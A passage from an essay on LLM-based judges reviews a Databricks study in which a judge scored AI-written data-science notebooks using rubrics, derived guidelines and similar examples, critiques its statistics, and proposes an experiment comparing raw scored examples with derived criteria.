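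In *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*, a second Databricks team (Nosov, Martinović and colleagues) tried the system on harder material, 50 data-science notebooks that an AI agent had written. Experts scored up to nine aspects of each notebook from 1 to 3 and gave a short reason for each score. The judge learned from three-quarters of the notebooks and scored the rest, and the team repeated this until the judge had scored every notebook. The table shows the average gap between the judge's scores and the experts'.

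| Aspect | Rubric only | Rubric and guidelines | Rubric, guidelines and similar notebooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model | 0.680 | 0.260 | 0.180 |
| Using the trained model | 0.562 | 0.268 | 0.125 |
| Handling missing data | 0.474 | 0.455 | 0.053 |
| Logging experiments | 0.062 | 0.396 | No significant change |

The guidelines alone produced most of the improvement for model training. They produced essentially no improvement for missing data, where the error almost disappeared once the judge also saw similar notebooks. The guidelines evidently left out whatever distinguished good from bad handling of missing data in the examples they were derived from.

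The result for logging is more worrying because the judge had been almost perfect before it received the guidelines. Perhaps a comment about one notebook was turned into a requirement for all of them, though Nosov and colleagues don't show which guidelines caused the errors. The similar notebooks seem to have corrected the problem, possibly by showing the judge where the experts had not applied the rule.

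They had expected the reverse, since 50 notebooks seemed too few to contain close matches. Similar examples had also done worse than a fixed set when Huynh and colleagues scored interviews. But here each example came with an expert's reason, which may help a judge decide how much the resemblance matters.

The samples are small. A fall from 0.474 to 0.053 would match a drop in total error from nine points to one over 19 notebooks. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because the team seems to have calculated them from samples of 100 notebooks drawn from only 50. Nosov and colleagues conclude that both stores are essential, but they report no test with the examples alone, so the guidelines may have added little once the judge had similar notebooks to read.

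### The same examples, raw and as criteria

A direct test of what is lost when scored examples are turned into criteria would start with one set of examples, say 20 essays scored by an expert. One judge would receive the essays with their scores, a second only the criteria a model derived from them, and a third both. All three would then score new essays of the same kind, followed by a different kind of work, such as letters or lab reports. The expert would also have scored all the new work.

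If the criteria left out distinctions that the scored essays contained, the judge with only the criteria would do worse on the new essays. If the criteria turned an incidental feature of the scored essays into a rule, that judge might do well on the new essays but badly on the letters. The judge with the raw essays could make the same mistake, so both judges need to score the letters. The experiment should also include criteria that the expert has spent ten minutes correcting, because readable criteria are better than hidden ones only if someone reads them.

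Databricks covered part of this by removing each store and comparing derived guidelines, past examples and both on new items. But the new items tested the same criterion as the old ones. Sun and colleagues tried their criteria on work that the examples barely covered, and found the losses on safety, but no judge in their experiment received the original pairs.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) makes a similar comparison for AI agents. On simulated shopping, household chores and everyday apps, agents with complete records of earlier attempts in their prompts did about as well as agents with lessons distilled from such records. The paper recommends testing any method that relies on distillation against the raw material. Raw examples may be riskier for judges than for agents, because an agent can often succeed by repeating steps that worked before, while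 a judge who repeats an earlier score will be wrong whenever a similar piece of work deserves a different one.
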